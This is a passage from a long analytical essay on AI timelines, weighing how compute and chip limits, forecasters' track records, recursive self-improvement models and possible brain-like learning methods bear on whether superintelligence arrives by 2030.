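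Money will run short if compute keeps growing fourfold a year. If chips keep improving at the present rate, spending would have to rise about 2.7-fold a year, from $1 trillion in 2027 to $7 trillion in 2029 and $19 trillion in 2030, which is roughly a sixth of current world output. AI revenue would have to pay for most of this. Todd puts that revenue at about $100 billion a year in October 2026 and notes that it has more than tripled every year for four years. Another four years at that pace would bring it to around $10 trillion.

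Revenue will stop growing at that pace if AI stops becoming more useful. In the scenario Todd considers the strongest case against his view, AI becomes superhuman at well-defined tasks but remains poor at messy, long-running work. A programmer who spends half the day coding, and codes ten times faster with AI, gets only about 1.8 times as much done. Once companies had automated the well-defined work, they would have little reason to buy much more AI, and investment would largely stop before chips ran short.

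Researchers will probably be the last resource to run short. OpenAI had about 300 employees in 2021 and about 3,000 in March 2025. Todd thinks such growth can easily continue to the end of the decade but will probably slow in the early 2030s, unless AI can substitute for researchers by then. If investment holds up, chip production is therefore the first limit on total compute, and will probably start to constrain it in 2028 or 2029.

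### What slower compute growth would do to progress

How much a slowdown matters depends on whether better methods can make up for missing chips. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume that they cannot. Their model has two equations:

Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Y is METR's time horizon, C is training compute, and A is the efficiency of the methods, so A × C is effective compute. The second equation describes how quickly researchers improve efficiency, which depends on E, the compute they have for experiments. β measures how much harder new ideas become to find. Eventually, efficiency grows at λ/β times the growth rate of experimental compute. The growth of both C and A then depends on how fast compute grows, so halving compute's growth rate halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

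Whitfill and colleagues applied this to OpenAI's projection of its compute spending, in which growth slows from about 2028. If the trend from 2019 to 2025 continued, AI would succeed at half of month-long tasks in 2029. The slowdown would delay this to 2033, and would delay success on 80% of such tasks by seven years. The delay is longer for the 80% level because more of the progress towards it comes after the slowdown begins.

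As a check, they compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The time horizon rose with compute at a similar rate in both, with some levelling off at the top. They consider this consistent with the model but not decisive. The model also assumes that automated researchers could not speed up progress on a fixed stock of chips.

The model fits events since 2024 poorly. The time horizon used to double every seven months and now doubles about every four, although compute growth has not sped up to match. OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold in each of 2024 and 2025. The faster doubling came largely from using compute differently, through reinforcement learning. A new method can therefore offset a slowdown in compute growth for some years, so the model's dates are probably too late. Researchers still need compute to find and test such methods.

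### Why the years before 2030 carry so much probability

An invented example shows how slower compute growth would lower the yearly chance of AGI. Suppose AGI needs somewhere between one and a million times the compute of late 2026, and each of the six factors of ten in that range is equally likely. If compute grows fourfold a year, it covers 0.6 of a factor of ten annually, so AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each year and a 30% chance of arriving by the end of 2029. If growth then falls to 50% a year, compute covers only 0.18 of a factor of ten annually, and the yearly chance drops to 3%.

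In this example, the slowdown moves the median date for AGI from the end of 2031 to 2036, and the latest possible date from the end of 2036 to 2053. It makes the next few years stand out, but it also lengthens the wait if AGI needs more compute than estimated. Making up a tenfold shortfall takes less than two years if compute grows fourfold a year, and almost six if it grows 50% a year.

Todd's own probabilities follow this pattern, though less sharply. He gives 40% to a fast scenario, in which AI has transformative effects within a few years, 30% to a medium one, in which those effects come before 2036, and 30% to everything else. He warns that each figure can move by 25 points depending on the day. If the fast scenario ends with 2029, his figures work out to about 12 percentage points a year until then and 5 a year from 2030 to 2035.

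Part of that drop reflects the chance that AGI will already have arrived. If it has not, his numbers imply roughly a 15% chance of it arriving in each year before 2030 and 11% in each year from then to 2035. This decline is modest for someone who presents 2030 as a fork in the road, but it is reasonable because a slowdown does not undo earlier progress. Even at 50% annual growth, compute increases more than sevenfold in five years. Epoch AI likewise sees no reason to expect a "wall" in 2029, since companies would keep adding chips and training new models even if their spending stayed flat.

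### Nesov's twenty years

AI could also begin to improve itself before the slowdown and still take decades to become superintelligent. Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI on the forum LessWrong, examines this possibility in *Twenty Years from RSI to Takeoff*. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, and he uses "takeoff" to mean the start of a software intelligence explosion.

Nesov begins from the observation that language models reason quickly but learn slowly. They produce text 100 to 1,000 times faster than people do. But to learn a deep new skill, they need someone to create exercises in it and train the next model, which takes weeks or months. AI may soon do all of this work itself. That would not make the cycle much faster, because much of the delay is waiting for chips to finish the training. His timeline then runs as follows:

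| Stage | Dates |
|---|---|
| AI can build its successors by present methods | 2028–2032 |
| AI makes robots useful for most kinds of work | 2030–2034 |
| An automated robot industry can support as much chip production as human industry | 2034–2039 |
| Ten yearly doublings raise that capacity about a thousandfold | 2044–2050 |

With a thousand times the compute, AI could go through the training cycle a thousand times faster, and discoveries that would have taken centuries would take months. On these dates, takeoff comes 16 to 18 years after self-improvement.

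Nesov offers this as an upper bound. In the comments he gives takeoff a 50% chance by 2032, before the compute slowdown is strongest. The long path applies only if no one, human or AI, finds a fundamentally better way to learn in the meantime, which he calls "not too unlikely". His views therefore resemble Todd's, with half the probability in the next few years and much of the rest spread over decades.

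One commenter doubted that growth in compute would slow so much, since Nvidia plans faster chips and manufacturers will try to avoid another shortage. Nesov replied that transistors no longer shrink much and that each new generation of chips needs more time on the lithography machines. The computing power produced each year may therefore grow little faster than the number of machines. Todd's estimate for ASML supports Nesov. Other commenters expected investors to pay for mass production of robots before the robots were profitable, as they did with data centres. That would bring the later dates forward.

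The final step of the timeline is less certain. A training run adjusts the model's parameters many times in sequence, and extra chips can shorten that sequence only to a point. A thousand times the compute would let AI run many more experiments at once, but each might still take days. The timeline also assumes that an entire industry doubles every year, and no country has industrialised at anything like that pace. If experiments take too long or industry grows too slowly, 2050 is no longer an upper bound.

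### How the forecasters have done so far

Many AI forecasts for 2025 and 2026 can already be checked, unlike those for 2030. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of these forecasts. Several came from LEAP, a three-year survey of AI experts, the public and superforecasters (people with outstanding records of predicting world events). The Forecasting Research Institute describes the panel in *Introducing LEAP*.

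Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but were still too slow. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they predicted for six months ahead generally took between six and eighteen. Some of the forecasts that Todd checked were:

| Forecaster | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | OpenAI and Anthropic reach $90 billion in yearly revenue by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
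| Over 1,000 AI researchers (median) | AI solves a problem such as a Millennium Prize problem around 2054 | September 2026 |
| *AI 2027* | The largest AI company earns $38 billion a year in September 2026 | About $65 billion |
| Todd | AI scores 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems, by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Todd | AI scores 23% on the programming test LiveCodeBench Pro by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
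| Todd | 7% chance that AI solves a Millennium Prize problem by December 2027 | September 2026 |
| Todd | Leading AI companies earn $225 billion a year by the end of 2026 | About $100 billion in October 2026 |

For three of five forecasts that Todd made for LEAP, the outcome fell within his stated range. For the other two, he predicted much slower progress than occurred. Revenue is the only measure he may have overestimated. He and most other forecasters correctly expected that AI would have no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

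Todd thinks he did well on the 80% time horizon too. Most forecasters expected it to reach three hours by the end of 2026, while he predicted six. AI reached three hours in April, but his article for 80,000 Hours still gives three hours as the figure for September, so the time horizon would have to double in about three months for his forecast to be right.

Todd blames his misses mainly on hedging. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he often forecast a rate halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the faster trend continued. He also misjudged how benchmark scores grow. Under steady exponential progress, a score that rises from 2% to 4% should later rise from 10% to 20% in the same amount of time, but he expected something closer to 10% to 12%.

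Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a survey of predictions for 2025. The median forecast for FrontierMath was close, at 40% compared with a result of 40.7%. The same respondents underestimated progress on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, where they expected 62% and AI scored 82%.

The groups ranked in the same order in a 2022 tournament as in Todd's scoring. Superforecasters had given the progress that occurred on four AI benchmarks an average probability of 9.7%, and experts had given it 24.6%. Both groups expected too much of green hydrogen and carbon capture, so they did not underestimate technology in general. Across 38 questions on all subjects, individual forecasters failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

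This record is a good reason to distrust anyone who dismisses AGI by 2030 on the grounds that AI progress usually disappoints, but it is weaker evidence that AGI will arrive by then. Many of the forecasts missed for the same reason, the acceleration after 2024, so they are not independent tests of anyone's judgement. Most also concern mathematics, programming or revenue, and progress in those areas is weak evidence of progress on the messy work central to Todd's strongest counterargument. Naam's figures from inside OpenAI and Google suggest that progress on such work has been slower.

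The forecasting record also doesn't test Todd's claim about a turning point. The forecasters who trusted the trend did best while compute was growing rapidly. Todd argues that this growth will soon slow, and extending a trend is least reliable when its causes change. In the 2022 tournament, participants' accuracy on short-range questions also had no clear relationship with their views about risks over the rest of the century.

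Company leaders' forecasts have the same problem. In January 2025, Dario Amodei expected powerful AI within two to three years. If his forecast slips by the same proportion as the leaders' six-month predictions did, the adjusted date would be anywhere from 2027 to 2034, but nobody knows whether longer forecasts slip that way.

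## The case that compute and data, not clever algorithms, limit self-improvement

Once growth in compute slows, AI can keep improving at the old pace only if researchers, human or automated, get more out of the chips that companies already have. Many sceptics of a software intelligence explosion doubt that this could go on for long. They expect AI to do much or even all of AI research, and they still expect progress to follow the supply of chips and data. Their argument has four steps:

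1. Most past gains in AI came from more compute and better data.
2. Finding a better method, and proving that it works, itself takes large experiments.
3. AI researchers multiply the number of ideas, but they do not multiply chips or real-world data.
4. Self-improvement therefore weakens unless compute and data both keep growing.

The claim about experiments matters more to the argument than the claim about past gains. The modest training runs behind most of Anthropic's 2026 models suggest that much of the improvement came from better methods and data. But if researchers needed ever larger experiments to find those methods, discoveries would still slow on a fixed stock of chips.

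AI researchers also run on chips that could be running experiments. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* concludes that if a company's staff already have more good ideas than it can test, an AI researcher whose ideas are no better than the best human's adds nothing, so the company should run no copies of it. Running copies becomes worthwhile once the AI can predict better than the best human which experiments will succeed.

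That conclusion is too strong, because the best human does not choose most of a company's experiments. The AI Futures Project thinks a top researcher's taste is worth about four times a median researcher's, so an AI that only equalled the best person could improve the average experiment. It could also write faster code or stop failing runs early. These gains are limited too, but they might be large.

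Data is a similar constraint outside mathematics and programming. Patel and Kokotajlo expect AI to overcome it by learning from far less experience, but Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* argues that learning this way will probably require new paradigms. In a passage quoted in Smith's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026), Patel also expects automated engineers to build tens of thousands of times more training environments than exist now. These environments would help most where a computer can grade the result.

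A LessWrong post, *the ai explosion might never happen*, discusses a "software fizzle", in which software progress slows down when the stock of chips is fixed. Software can still improve quickly, and even accelerate, but only if the supply of computing power also grows quickly or accelerates.

### The Bitter Lesson

*The Bitter Lesson*, a 2019 essay by the reinforcement learning pioneer Rich Sutton, is the best-known statement of the idea that compute matters more than clever algorithms. Sutton concluded from seventy years of AI research that general methods that make use of computation are the most effective in the long run, by a large margin. Researchers repeatedly built their own understanding of a problem into their programs. This helped at first, but progress then levelled off, and eventually someone overtook them with a simpler method and far more computation.

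Chess is his first example. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by searching enormous numbers of positions, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode how people understand the game. Search also succeeded in Go twenty years later, combined with learning from self-play. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs that used human knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract. In computer vision, networks that learned their own features replaced hand-designed ones.

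Methods still matter. Sutton recommends two families of methods, search and learning, because they keep improving as computation grows. People had to invent the methods that won, including the convolutional networks that transformed computer vision, and plenty of other methods would have wasted the same hardware. The history favors methods that scale, but it does not show that compute would have been enough without them, or that nobody will find a method that needs much less compute.

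The essay is also weaker evidence against a software intelligence explosion than it may seem. Sutton explains the pattern by the falling cost of computation, which lets designs that can use more of it overtake designs that seem clever on current machines. A software explosion would happen within a year or so, before computation became much cheaper. Automated AI research could even count as an application of the lesson, since it replaces human insight with search and learning on a huge scale.

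### Erdil's doubts about a fixed stock of chips

Ege Erdil, who works at Google DeepMind, gives a "software-only singularity" a 10–20% chance of happening within three years, because he thinks the evidence is too thin to justify more. In the debate that Patel hosted, he described it as starting from a fixed pool of compute and a roughly fixed amount of data, apart from synthetic data. Better AI uses this pool more efficiently to improve AI again, and the loop continues through many factors of ten before it stops. This might produce ten years of progress in six months.

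His median estimate for full automation is 2040, but he expects a great deal of progress before then. He expects that by the end of 2027, AI will be able to control robots that do simple physical tasks, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed, and to beat any video game on Steam, the largest online games shop.

However, the lack of direct evidence is a reason for a wide range of views, and a probability as low as 10% needs further argument. No company has ever vastly increased its research talent without also adding chips, so nobody would have seen a software explosion by now even if one were possible.

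In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper for the research organisation GovAI, Tadepalli (2026) fits a model to recent progress and gets a higher number. With compute and human labour held fixed, 49% of the simulations end in a software explosion. In the model, greater capability lets AI do a larger share of research tasks, while greater efficiency lets it do more work on the tasks it has already taken over with the same compute. An explosion requires each to improve fast enough on its own. Tadepalli finds that capability is probably improving fast enough, while efficiency is close enough to the threshold to fall on either side.

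This is closer to Erdil's view than it looks, because the 49% has no deadline, while Erdil's range covers only three years. An explosion in that time also requires AI to take over the research soon enough. If that had a 40% chance, the probability of an explosion within three years would be 0.49 × 0.4, or about 20%. For 10%, the chance of timely automation would have to be about 20%. Kokotajlo thinks full automation of AI research is slightly more likely than not in 2027 alone. Much of his disagreement with Erdil could therefore be about when automation arrives.

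### Naam's estimate of the loop

Ramez Naam, a futurist and science fiction writer, estimates in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) that the self-improvement feedback loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger than it is today to sustain itself, let alone run away.

Such estimates depend on elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage by which an output rises when its input rises by 1%. Wu (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, shows that whether AI progress accelerates depends on the product of the elasticities around each loop. In the simplest case, AI that is 1% better produces a% more research, and 1% more research makes AI b% better. The strength of the loop is then g = a × b, and an improvement of 1% from outside the loop eventually becomes an improvement of

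1 + g + g² + g³ + … = 1 / (1 − g) percent

as long as g is below 1. If g is 1 or more, the sum has no limit and the improvement sustains itself. On this scale, Naam's estimate amounts to a g of between 0.1 and 0.2. Feedback that weak would make steady progress 11–25% faster than it would otherwise be.

Naam assumes diminishing returns at every step of the loop. One step looks especially weak in OpenAI's figures, which he recalls in a follow-up, *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* OpenAI's use of tokens, the fragments of text that models process, rose 124-fold per researcher, while experiments per researcher rose only 1.6-fold. These figures imply an elasticity of log 1.6 / log 124, or about 0.1. At that rate, doubling the number of experiments would take about a thousand times as many tokens. If all the other steps together passed on gains in full, this step would still leave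 the loop ten times too weak.

Token use is a doubtful measure of research effort, though. Tokens have become cheap enough to use on trivial work, and a model may use many more of them to do one task more carefully. The number of experiments is also a doubtful measure of results. If chips limited how many experiments OpenAI could run, AI may have helped by making each one more informative, and the count would not show that.

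A more serious problem is that Naam measured the loop while people still ran it. OpenAI's models finished only 86% of research tasks lasting under 15 minutes without human help. At Anthropic, AI collaborated on or led more than 90% of research and development tasks but completed none autonomously. When every task needs a person, the number of people limits the whole process, no matter how many tokens the models produce.

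Economic theory predicts a weak self-improvement loop at this stage even if an explosion is coming. New Things Under the Sun's *What if we could automate invention?* (2022) explains a model by the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, in which growth runs away only once invention is fully automated. Growth stays steady if people still have to do some sufficiently important part. Naam answers that diminishing returns would remain under full automation, and he expects a runaway loop to require a major conceptual breakthrough. He may be right, but we cannot use data from partly automated research to estimate how large those returns will be under full automation.

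In a follow-up, Naam considers the hope that large numbers of AI researchers could drive self-improvement. About 10,000 agents worked at once on the Navier–Stokes problem, and forecasters imagine millions working on AI. In one well-known model of a software explosion, twice as many researchers produce twice as many papers. In another, by Alan Chan and colleagues, doubling effective research labour makes software improve 2.6 times as fast. Naam finds nothing like this in experiments with teams of agents. On hard problems, each tenfold increase in team size typically adds a gain no larger than the last.

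Those experiments measure how much extra agents help with one hard problem, but an AI company has thousands of separate questions to investigate. Naam accepts that output on independent jobs can grow in proportion to the number of workers. Test scores may also flatten for reasons unrelated to agents. A reader of *intelligence scales as the logarithm of compute and data*, another LessWrong post, pointed out that gains on any fixed test must shrink as scores approach the maximum, and that test designers choose problems that AI will not master too quickly.

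Events since September also count against Naam's estimate. Smith lists a lack of acceleration in AI progress among Naam's main arguments, but six weeks later METR reported that the pace of Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR guessed AI caused about 80% of the speed-up. If AI is making progress 1.7 times as fast, as the AI Futures forecasters infer, the formula above gives a g of about 0.4. The loop would then need to be about 2.5 times stronger, rather than 5 to 10 times.

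This rough calculation assumes the speed-up is permanent. Overcoming Bias' *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?* lists more mundane explanations for METR's result, including a one-time jump and a shift of training compute towards reinforcement learning. Wu's own estimate, published before METR's report, is that the feedback is too weak to sustain itself but appears to be strengthening. If so, how quickly the gap is closing matters more than its size in any one month.

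### Lambert's lossy self-improvement

A loop can also weaken because improvements get lost between one model and the next. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, expects this to happen. He says in *Lossy self-improvement* (Lambert, 2026) that recursive self-improvement needs models that can keep building their successors, improvements that get bigger each time, and no loss of efficiency along the way. He thinks models will become central to AI development but that friction will undermine all three conditions. He expects progress to look closer to linear than exponential in hindsight.

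Much of the friction arises because lowering a model's error on a test does not always make the model more useful. Agents are good at lowering the error when they run training experiments with autoresearch, a tool released by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. In the later stages of training, Lambert says, over 90% of the challenge is getting the last 1–3% of performance, especially without making the model worse at something else. The best researchers make many ideas work together, which is a very different skill from optimising one score.

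Some direct evidence supports him. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a test in which agents tried to answer the main questions of two unpublished AI papers. They had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of compute and model use. The papers' original authors rejected both results. The agents gave up their most ambitious aims within a day, and when reviews found problems, they added caveats instead of changing their approach.

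But this test does little to support the claim that compute is the bottleneck. Both agents finished with more than half of their model-use budget unspent. They lacked judgement, which more chips would not have given them. If poor judgement is holding back automated research, a better model could remove that obstacle, and progress could speed up suddenly without new hardware.

METR's finding is a problem for Lambert's prediction of roughly linear progress, at least at Anthropic and on the well-specified tasks that METR considered. A reader of Interconnects had already raised a different objection to an earlier version of his argument. The reader argued that once AI can do all research engineering, people working without AI would need perhaps five more years to build an AI that could do all of AI research. Automated engineers would shorten that time even if they couldn't do all of the research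 themselves. The friction Lambert describes would have to cancel most of their help to prevent an acceleration.

Lambert (2026) concedes a good deal in his more recent forecast, *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*. He thinks models will be superhuman at engineering large clusters of chips within a few years. He also thinks it reasonable to predict that AI will automate pretraining research within two or three years, at least the choice of architecture and data for today's kind of model. Companies have already cut the cost of serving some models by 10–30% after release, and he expects the cost of a given level of intelligence to keep falling almost exponentially.

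Lambert denies that any of this will make models dramatically different in nature. He and Patel therefore agree about much of the automation but disagree about what researchers will discover with it. Experiments that are easy to run in large numbers might only perfect the present kind of model, or they might lead to a better one. Lambert's evidence that agents are good at narrow optimisation favours the first outcome, but it comes from current agents, which he expects to improve greatly.

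### Garicano and Imas on ideas that get harder to find

Friction matters more if good ideas are getting harder to find. Luis Garicano, of the London School of Economics, and Alex Imas, of Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago, estimate an economic model of self-improvement and conclude that ideas in AI research probably are getting harder to find, which makes an intelligence explosion less likely. As Smith summarises their work, AI progress has accelerated, but each unit of progress has required more research spending than the last.

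The same thing has happened in other industries. New Things Under the Sun's *Innovation (mostly) Gets Harder* reviews a study by Nicholas Bloom and three other economists. The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years for half a century, but the research effort behind each doubling has grown nearly twentyfold since 1971. For corn and soybeans, research effort rose at least sixfold, but yields grew no faster. Cotton and wheat were partial exceptions, since steady effort produced steady gains for long periods.

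An intelligence explosion is still possible as ideas get harder to find, if AI gets better at finding them quickly enough. Economists describe this balance with a number called the returns to research, or r. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, defines r so that doubling the research input multiplies the output by 2^r. In simple models, self-improvement accelerates if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1.

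Transistor counts doubled about twenty times in the first four decades after 1971, while research effort grew twentyfold, which is a little over four doublings. That puts r, the number of doublings in transistor count per doubling of research effort, at roughly 5, even though ideas had become much harder to find. Chip progress did not explode, because doubling the transistors on a chip did not double the number of chip designers. With an AI that does AI research, improvements to the AI could also increase the research effort.

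Garicano and Imas's finding therefore lowers the odds of an explosion only to the extent that it shows r is low. Rising spending per unit of progress is imperfect evidence of a low r, because spending can rise even when ideas aren't getting harder to find. Companies in a race will pay much more to get a result a few months earlier, and competition for staff has made each researcher more expensive.

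Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* measures research effort by the number of researchers and reaches the opposite conclusion, that software gains probably outpace the growing effort they require. This measure is also flawed, because the number of AI researchers and the compute available to them grew together, so some of the gains the study credits to people may have come from compute. If most of those gains did, automated researchers on a fixed stock of chips would achieve much less than the study estimates. Both estimates therefore depend on how far research effort can replace compute.

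Garicano told Mounk, in *Luis Garicano on the Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, that AI is probably as big a revolution as the Industrial Revolution, but he expects the slowest steps to hold back growth. AI could invent any number of cancer drugs, and each would still need years of clinical trials. Large training runs could slow AI research in the same way, though companies can shorten them far more easily than doctors can shorten a trial.

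### How the argument fits with 2030

Someone can accept all four steps of the argument and still expect superintelligence by 2030. Suppose training compute grows fourfold a year and better methods triple its efficiency each year. Effective compute then grows twelvefold a year, or about 21,000-fold in four years. If that is enough to reach superintelligence, and data keeps up, self-improvement doesn't have to become self-sustaining.

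The same assumptions make the forecast very sensitive to a shortage of chips. If compute growth falls to 50% a year and progress in methods slows in proportion, efficiency grows by only 38% a year. Effective compute then rises about 18-fold in four years.

Naam expects very rapid progress by the standards of almost any other technology. Smith, who is agnostic about a software explosion, thinks the present steady pace will make AI superhuman in most fields within fairly few years. So a low probability of a software explosion doesn't by itself imply that superintelligence is decades away. Erdil's median of 2040 needs further support, such as doubts about how long compute and data can keep growing or how quickly AI will master physical work.

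Self-improvement could also greatly speed up progress without causing runaway growth. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) identifies a class of growth that is faster than exponential but never reaches infinity at a finite date. Growth that does reach infinity requires the time for each cycle of self-improvement to shrink rapidly towards zero. Automated researchers would therefore have to shorten the experiments and training runs as well as the thinking between them. With a fixed stock of chips, they could do that only by learning as much from much smaller runs.

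## The case that a new learning method is needed and could arrive on modest hardware

The human brain shows that it is possible to learn from far less data than language models use. Someone who heard or read 30,000 words a day for 20 years would take in about 220 million words. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), mentions collections of training text of up to three trillion tokens, roughly ten thousand times as much. If researchers found a method that learned as efficiently as the brain, the chips that companies already own might be enough for superintelligence. The strong form of the claim about compute and data would then be false.

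The brain's compute is harder to estimate. *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* puts 30 years of human learning at between 10²³ and 10²⁵ FLOP. GPT-3's training run falls within that range, and Grok 4's used 50 times the upper end. But learning also requires moving numbers in and out of memory, and by that measure the largest training runs have only recently caught up with 30 years of human learning. The essay estimates that a brain moves 10²³ to 10²⁵ bytes over that time. AI chips do 100 to 1,000 operations for each byte they move, so Grok 4's run would have moved between 5 × 10²³ and 5 × 10²⁴ bytes, well within the brain's range.

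The brain also runs on about 20 watts. This is partly because neurons use little power, and a chip running the same method might need far more. So the brain shows that an efficient method exists, but not that it would use little power on chips or that anyone will find it soon.

### Byrnes's argument for a sudden advance

Steven Byrnes, a physicist at the Astera Institute, expects someone to find such a method. His essay *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) starts from the cortex, the brain's outer layer, made of about 100 million similar units. He regards it as more or less a single learning algorithm that starts out random and learns everything from vision to language. The brain's design has to fit in the human genome, so the algorithm can't be very complicated. It can't be narrowly specialised either, because a brain that evolved on the African savannah went on to invent farming, science and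 rockets.

Byrnes thinks that language models lack this algorithm and that developers make up for it with enormous compute and engineering. He guesses that an AI with the right algorithm could reach adult human level on roughly one gaming graphics card, using less than a thousandth of the compute that went into language models in 2022. A thousandth of GPT-4's training compute is 2 × 10²² FLOP. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the essay, *Foom and doom 1*, put the 2025 price of 3 × 10²³ FLOP at about $200,000. At that price, a run of that size would cost about $13,000, and Anthropic's present computing bill would pay for three million of them a year. Byrnes's estimate is very uncertain because it rests largely on his own opinions about what the brain computes.

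Byrnes also expects the advance to be sudden. Once the new kind of AI does anything impressive, he thinks superintelligence would take at most perhaps 30 more person-years of research and about two calendar years. *AI 2027* envisions millions of person-years for the same stretch. Language models became useful early because they imitate human writing, which gave them a great deal of knowledge. A brain-like AI would have to build up its knowledge from experience, as DeepMind's AlphaZero did when it learned board games by playing against itself. Byrnes argues that reaching the level of a skilled person is most of the work, and that going far beyond it mostly takes more training. The advance would be fast even without recursive self-improvement, because an AI good enough to take over AI research would already be most of the way to superintelligence.

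Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, in a reply to *Foom & Doom 1*, expects a slower advance. He thinks developers would first have a crude version of the new method, run it on huge clusters to compensate, and combine it with language models. He expects a larger cluster to produce an AI that automates much of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card. He also disputes the comparison with AlphaZero, because programs took many years to pass through the human range in chess and Go. He estimates that even AlphaZero needed 30 to 300 times more compute to go from skilled to strongly superhuman.

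Their disagreement greatly affects estimates of how much compute superintelligence would need. Multiplying Byrnes's 2 × 10²² FLOP by 300 gives 6 × 10²⁴, less than a third of the compute used to train GPT-4. Greenblatt imagines an early version that needs a thousand times the compute of a human lifetime to match top experts. If a lifetime is 3 × 10²³ FLOP, that is 3 × 10²⁶, within reach of existing clusters. But another 30- to 300-fold increase would bring the total to between 18 and 180 times the compute used to train Grok 4, so existing chips would be enough only if researchers also made the method much more efficient.

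One objection is that if such a powerful method existed, someone would have found it by now. In 2025 Byrnes answered by pointing to the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had failed to prove despite a million-dollar prize. A proof can be elegant in hindsight and still be extremely hard to find. Byrnes also expects language models to remain research tools, comparable to programming software, and doubts that they will discover the new method themselves. That doubt became harder to sustain in November 2026, when a proof found with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, although proving a conjecture is not the same as inventing a way of learning.

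### Sutskever's age of research

Ilya Sutskever also thinks that present methods lack something fundamental. He co-wrote the 2012 paper on AlexNet, an image-recognition network that helped start the deep learning boom, and co-founded OpenAI. He left OpenAI in 2024 and founded Safe Superintelligence, which has raised $3 billion. In *Ilya Sutskever*, a November 2025 interview with Patel, he called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and said AI was now "back to the age of research again, just with big computers". He thought another hundredfold increase in scale would make a difference but not transform everything.

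Sutskever's main complaint is that models generalise much worse than people. He compares two students of competitive programming, one who practises for 10,000 hours and another who does well after 100. The second will probably have the better career, and he thinks models are a more extreme version of the first. Developers train them on every available problem and then generate more, so it is unsurprising that their skill carries over poorly to other work.

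Part of the difference may be how people judge their own progress. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, a model may take thousands of steps before it receives a grade, and it learns nothing until then. A value function estimates along the way how well things are going, as when a chess player realises that losing a piece was a mistake before the game is lost. Sutskever thinks people have a very robust value function, which lets a teenager learn to drive without a teacher grading every attempt. Byrnes expects brain-like AI to have something similar. Shapira, in *The Man Who Might SOLVE AI Alignment*, describes Byrnes's version as based on actor-critic reinforcement learning, in which one part chooses actions and another evaluates them. But Sutskever says a value function would only make learning faster, and he considers poor generalisation the deeper problem. He declined to describe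 his ideas for solving it, so outsiders can't assess them.

Sutskever argued that important ideas don't need the largest computers. He pointed out that AlexNet's developers used two graphics chips, and that the first transformer experiments used between 8 and 64 chips from 2017, which he equated to about two current ones. Patel replied that the transformer became standard only because it kept working at larger and larger scales. Sutskever agreed, and also accepted that more compute helps to build the best possible system. His examples show that a breakthrough can begin on modest hardware, but not that superintelligence could run on it. They also include only ideas that succeeded, and a company with 50 promising ideas still has to find out which ones work at scale.

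Lambert thinks Sutskever was right in some ways but early. Coding agents now make research much easier, and he sees the start of an era in which good ideas can be worth much more than good execution in software. That would help small groups with unusual ideas, since they would need fewer engineers to try them.

### How large the data gap really is

Comparing 220 million words with three trillion tokens leaves out most of what a person learns from. If the eyes send the brain a megabyte of information a second, twenty years of waking life would supply about 400 trillion bytes, more than thirty times as much as the three trillion tokens contain. But much of that visual data can't be essential, because people born blind still learn to speak and reason. Sutskever adds that young children see little variety, because they spend most of their time at home.

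Driving is a common example of the gap, because a teenager can learn in a few dozen hours while self-driving cars train on vastly more. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* (2026) objects that the teenager has already had about two decades of pretraining, and driving lessons are only the final adjustment. A fairer comparison would start with a model that already understood roads, objects and other people. In a discussion of the essay, Byrnes agreed that the usual comparison is unfair, but said his own point was that AI still lacks abilities that people have, whatever the reason.

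Evolution may also have supplied some of the learning in advance. Sutskever accepts this for vision and movement, which were useful to our ancestors for hundreds of millions of years. Experiments with simple video games suggest that knowledge people inherit or learn beforehand matters a lot. People lose much of their advantage over programs in games where such knowledge doesn't help, and programs with built-in ideas of objects, physics and goals can learn nearly as quickly as people.

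Sutskever counters that people also learn mathematics and programming well, though neither existed for most of human evolution. He infers that people have a better general method of learning. The size of the genome gives this some support, since its roughly three billion letters hold at most about 750 megabytes. The 671 billion parameters of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese language model, would take up about 900 times that at one byte each. People therefore can't have inherited anything like a trained language model, although they may have inherited an excellent learning rule and a useful set of drives. If so, it took the long history of evolution to find the method, but each new brain can use it without repeating the search. AI developers would also have to find it only once, though that could take a long time.

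Some of the gap has persisted. In *The sample efficiency black hole*, Patel (2026) doubts that training has become much more data-efficient in recent years and attributes more of the progress to broader and better data. But nobody has measured how large the gap would be if people and models started with the same knowledge and experience, so the ten-thousandfold difference in text is a poor guide to how much a better method could save.

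### Why a small-scale discovery may still need scale

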